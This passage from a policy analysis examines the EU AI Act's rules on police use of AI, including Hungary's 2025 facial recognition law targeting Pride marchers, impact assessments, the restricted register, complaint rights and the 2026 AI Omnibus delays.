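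In August 2024, Iwańska and colleagues expected most countries to pass laws allowing remote biometric identification (RBI), because the exceptions had wide support in the Council, but only Ireland and Sweden had begun to do so. They named Germany and Austria as critics of the exceptions that might adopt tighter rules or a full ban. Two countries are weak evidence that the Act legitimises facial recognition, especially as Ireland's government had announced its plans for police use in 2022, well before the Act was final. A proper test would require a country that gave up facial recognition under data protection law and revived it because of the Act.

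### Hungary's law on Pride marches

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed three amendments with little regard for the Act's limits. It did so within 24 hours and without public debate, according to ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025). The amendments allowed police to ban Pride marches, made attending a banned march an infraction and extended facial recognition to all infractions. Infractions are offences too minor to be crimes, such as jaywalking, an example given in the joint legal analysis on EDRi's site. Participants faced fines of up to 500 euros and organisers up to a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

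Viktor Orbán's government defended its restrictions as child protection. It also changed the constitution so that a child's right to protection and moral development overrides every other right except the right to life. In a submission to the UN, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other groups objected that the amendment removes any need to weigh rights against each other or to ask whether a restriction is proportionate.

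In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), published in September before a Pride march in Pécs, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings. They argued that the new rules introduced real-time RBI against protesters, in direct breach of Article 5. If the identification is real-time, they are right. Attending a march is not one of the 16 listed offences, and even the organisers' maximum sentence was far below the four-year threshold. The exceptions for missing persons and terrorist threats do not cover marchers either.

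It is harder to determine whether the Hungarian system works in real time. Police send a still image to a forensic institute, which compares it with a database. If an officer photographs a woman at the march and receives her name twenty minutes later, while she is still in the crowd, the identification should count as real-time under the Commission's guidelines, even though no live video was involved. If the name arrives the following week and a fine follows, the identification is "post" and Article 5 does not forbid it. The use of still images therefore does not settle the question, and the groups' case depends on how fast the system is and how the police use it.

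A "post" system would also not have to comply with Article 26(10) yet, because that rule has been delayed. Once it applies, Hungary would have to show a link to a criminal offence. This is difficult if the offence is only an infraction, although EU courts have sometimes treated minor offences as criminal. Until then, opponents would have to rely on the Charter and the EU directive on data protection in policing.

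The Commission drew the same distinction in its public response in March 2025, when a spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test" and that the Commission should be very clear. The Commission was not clear, and no enforcement of the bans was announced in their first year, in Hungary or elsewhere.

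Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban and the threat of facial recognition. Most estimates put the crowd at 100,000 or more, the largest in the event's history, and the police later announced that they would not fine participants. The turnout counts against any simple version of the claim that facial recognition deters protesters. But the city's mayor supported the march, and it had become a protest against the government. A few dozen people in a provincial town, without such protection, might have stayed home.

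Orbán lost power in the elections of April 2026. That June the police accepted the notice for the next Budapest Pride, but HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that provisions officials could use against marchers were still in force. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The 2025 ban on Pride marches relied on those provisions, so the vote takes away its main legal basis. The vote does not repeal the power to use facial recognition for minor infractions, which is in a separate act.

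## Impact assessments, registers and complaints when police use AI

Police software that the Act neither bans nor exempts can still be high-risk. If it is, its users must assess its effect on people's rights, enter it in an EU register and notify the people it affects. Critics object that the police can do much of this in private and skip some of it.

Suppose a police force buys software to help detectives assess people whom evidence already links to burglaries. The ban on predictive policing allows this. The software scores each suspect to show detectives whom to investigate first. Meanwhile, a city welfare office buys software to help decide who is eligible for benefits. Both tools are on the Act's high-risk list, but neither buyer has any high-risk duties yet because the AI Omnibus, the simplification law of July 2026, postponed them.

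### Declaring a system not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide at the outset that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as improving work a person has already finished or preparing material for someone else's assessment. The provider needs nobody's approval, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. ECNL and its partners called this a "dangerous loophole" in April 2024 because it removes the buyer's high-risk duties as well as the provider's. They feared that providers would describe influential software as merely preparatory.

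The vendor of the suspect-scoring tool cannot use this loophole. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 6*, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and the copy of the list published by SpringLex (2024) includes police profiling during investigations. ECNL's analysis does not mention this limit, which applies to some of the systems ECNL is most worried about.

The loophole matters more for tools that evaluate things instead of people. Software that judges whether a video is reliable evidence is also on the list, but its vendor could argue that it only prepares material for a detective. A detective who can't check the result will probably accept it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) include a section on how human involvement affects a system's classification.

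### The impact assessment

Before they first use their tools, the police and the welfare office must both carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27, set out on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, asks them to describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm those people risk;
- how staff will oversee it;
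- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

Police and other public bodies must send the results of their impact assessments to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. They may be excused from sending them if the regulator, for exceptional reasons such as public security, has authorised a system without the usual checks. Apart from this exception, the police have the same assessment duties as a welfare office.

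ECNL had campaigned for more than this. It wanted authorities and companies to publish their findings, and affected people, especially those from marginalised groups, to have a real say in them. ECNL and its partners credit themselves with persuading the EU to adopt FRIAs, but they objected to the final version on three grounds.

One criticism is that the buyer must list possible harms but has no clear duty to decide whether they are acceptable, or to prevent them. The wording of Article 27 supports this. A police force could write that its tool will probably give young men from one district inflated scores, describe its complaints procedure and start using the tool. That might well be unlawful under data protection law or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the force would not have to address the question in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The necessity and proportionality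 test in Skoric's 2023 paper would require it to do so. An organisation that wants a tool will often find its harms acceptable, but a written justification at least gives a regulator or a judge something to test.

ECNL and its partners also objected that legislators had removed the duty to consult outsiders. According to Iwańska and colleagues, the Act mentions consultation only in its preamble, so a police force may ask residents about a scoring tool but doesn't have to. The need for secrecy cannot explain this choice, because a welfare office is equally free not to consult, and police can discuss a type of software with residents without revealing whom they are investigating.

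The third objection is the most serious. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish their results, which affects what anyone outside the government can do about the other two problems.

### The restricted register

Article 49 requires both providers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them to register in the EU database. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see. The European Commission's *Article 49* and *Annex VIII* show how public and secure entries differ.

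| Information | Welfare office's tool | Police tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, name and purpose of the system | Public | Restricted |
| Data it uses and how it works | Public | No entry |
| Instructions for use | Public | No entry |
| Who is using it | Public | Restricted |
| Summary of the FRIA | Public | No entry |
| Summary of the data protection assessment | Public | No entry |

Police therefore disclose even less than some critics thought. Iwańska and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that police would file their FRIA findings in the restricted section, but Article 49(4) does not require this. The regulator receives the findings separately, under Article 27. The report was too pessimistic about tests of police systems in real-world conditions. It said these need no registration, but Article 49(4) requires a shortened entry in the restricted section.

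If a vendor declares a police system not high-risk, the system's restricted entry does not include the condition the vendor relied on, so the regulator has to ask for it. For other systems, the public entry still includes the condition, but the AI Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) removed the short summary of the vendor's reasons and the list of countries where the system is in use. It made these cuts even though its preamble calls such registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Iwańska and colleagues had recommended searching the public register for vendors that had wrongly exempted themselves, which will now be harder.

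A journalist could find the welfare office's tool in the register, read the summary of its risks and ask why the city bought it. To learn about the police tool, she would have to suspect that it existed, then file freedom of information requests or search procurement records. Iwańska and colleagues call this "total opacity" and say the situation is no better than before the Act. That is a little too strong, since a regulator with a list of police systems is better off than one without. But they are right that watchdogs cannot contest a system they don't know about.

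Police lobbying may have helped secure exceptions to the mandatory publication of AI systems that police use or develop. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers. The document says that the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act" and lists these exceptions among them. Lobbyists tend to claim credit for such changes, so the document does not prove that the board caused them. It is still better evidence of police influence than ECNL's general complaint, because it names a specific provision.

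### Secrecy and supervision

The police have good reasons for some secrecy. If a public register showed that a small force had bought a tool to detect one type of fraud, and what data the tool used, people committing that fraud could change their methods. People committing benefit fraud could do the same, but the Act still makes the welfare office's entry public.

The argument for secrecy justifies withholding details better than it justifies hiding that a tool exists. Most people know that police can tap phones, and phone taps still produce evidence. A public entry could name the supplier, the tool's general purpose and its main risks to people's rights, but leave out the data and indicators. If that would endanger an operation, publication could wait until it was over. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the restricted section omits how a system works, since no suspect can read that section.

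Defenders of the arrangement can say that the regulator carries out checks on the public's behalf. The preamble, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, gives access only to the European Commission and the national regulators. Under Article 74(8), the regulator for police systems is a data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. The regulator can demand documents that the register leaves out. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can also obtain documents through the regulator when it needs them for its work.

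This answers only part of the objection. ECNL and its partners warned that the new regulators might lack the money and staff to investigate. An equality body cannot open the restricted section itself, so it has to know what to ask for. Residents whom the police keep stopping may also notice a pattern that an inspector misses, but they can hardly criticise the inspector for overlooking a tool they don't know the police have. Annual figures on the number and kinds of police systems the regulator had examined would help without revealing anything about an investigation.

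### Notice and explanation

The Act generally requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. For the police, however, it refers to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing, which lets countries restrict this information. Iwańska and colleagues think it "very likely" that people will hear nothing about the risk scores police give them. The directive allows restrictions only as far and for as long as they are necessary and proportionate. A permanent ban on telling anyone would therefore be hard to defend, but a man who never learns that his score moved him up the detectives' list cannot make that argument.

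The Omnibus may help slightly, because it requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which contains the duty to inform people. In 2024, Iwańska and colleagues complained that the Commission planned no guidelines on that duty, and they recommended lobbying for some.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It appears to go further than the EU's general data protection law, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with AI support. But the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that the right does not apply where EU or national law provides an exception. Iwańska and colleagues expect governments to use such exceptions for policing and migration. It is also unclear whether the right would cover the man in the example, because moving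 him up a list of suspects may not count as a decision that affects him, although an arrest clearly would.

### Who can complain

In April 2024, ECNL and its partners wrote that organisations could file complaints on behalf of people harmed by credit scoring, but not on behalf of protesters whom the police had watched with biometric surveillance. They were right that organisations cannot represent the protesters, but their statement misleadingly suggests that organisations cannot complain at all. Under the final wording, given in RGPD's *Article 85*, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the regulator. This includes organisations, which according to Steptoe need no specific interest in the case. ECNL could therefore complain in its own name about face recognition at a march, even if nobody on its staff was there. Iwańska and colleagues clarified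 four months later that anyone may report an infringement, whether or not it affected them.

An organisation cannot use the Act to bring a collective claim for the marchers. The Act extends the EU's rules on collective lawsuits to AI, but those rules protect people as consumers, and people at a demonstration are not acting as consumers. A collective lawsuit can win compensation or a court order, whereas a regulator only has to take a complaint under Article 85 into account and need not issue a decision on it. Iwańska and colleagues recommended pressing regulators to tell people what became of their complaints, which countries could require in their own procedures.

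Protesters can also use the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets them authorise a non-profit organisation to bring a data protection complaint against the police for them. The AI Act leaves such remedies in place (Recital 170). This is probably the better choice for a protester who wants a ruling on her own case.

### The AI Omnibus

The right to complain took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which the Omnibus did not change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The high-risk rules were due to start that day too, but the Omnibus postponed them. Until they take effect, a complaint about the suspect-scoring tool can allege that it breaches a ban, but not that the police failed to assess it. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, which covers registration, but the article has little to apply to until the rules that classify systems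 as high-risk take effect.

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and negotiators agreed the text on 7 May 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as the law firm Garrigues reports in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for police, welfare offices and other users of systems on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

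Many police systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly before then. The preamble to the Omnibus applies this later deadline to the whole product line, so a force could buy the scoring tool in 2029 and still benefit from the delay if the vendor had sold one copy of the same model before December 2027.

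AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases do not have to meet the Act's requirements until the end of 2030, if they come into service before 2 August 2027. The databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts. The Omnibus left this delay unchanged. Statewatch calls it a "total exemption", but the Act's bans already apply to these systems. The delay still matters because eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, is building tools to profile travellers by algorithm, according to Statewatch.

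The European Commission defended the Omnibus mainly on practical grounds. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The final preamble says that applying the rules on time would have raised costs without justification, and that the changes do not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

ECNL and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, EDRi and Access Now, asked Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), they said the proposal "should never have been put forward". They argued that it weakened the Act, encouraged industry lobbying and made it normal to reopen protections that campaigners had fought to win.

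Late technical standards are a decent reason to give software companies more time, but a weaker reason to let police forces put off recording whom their software might harm, because a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends much less on those standards. The main loss in policing is the delay, since the duty to carry out a FRIA survives. Forces may now copy relevant parts of their data protection assessments into it, which saves work but may also encourage them to treat risks to free assembly as a question of data handling.

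The EU has also been slow to produce the tools buyers will need. The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the law, to develop a FRIA template, and the Omnibus repeats that it "shall develop" one. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, an undated guide from the compliance vendor Regulia, says the office had not published the template. None appears to have come out since, and it is unclear whether the register is open.
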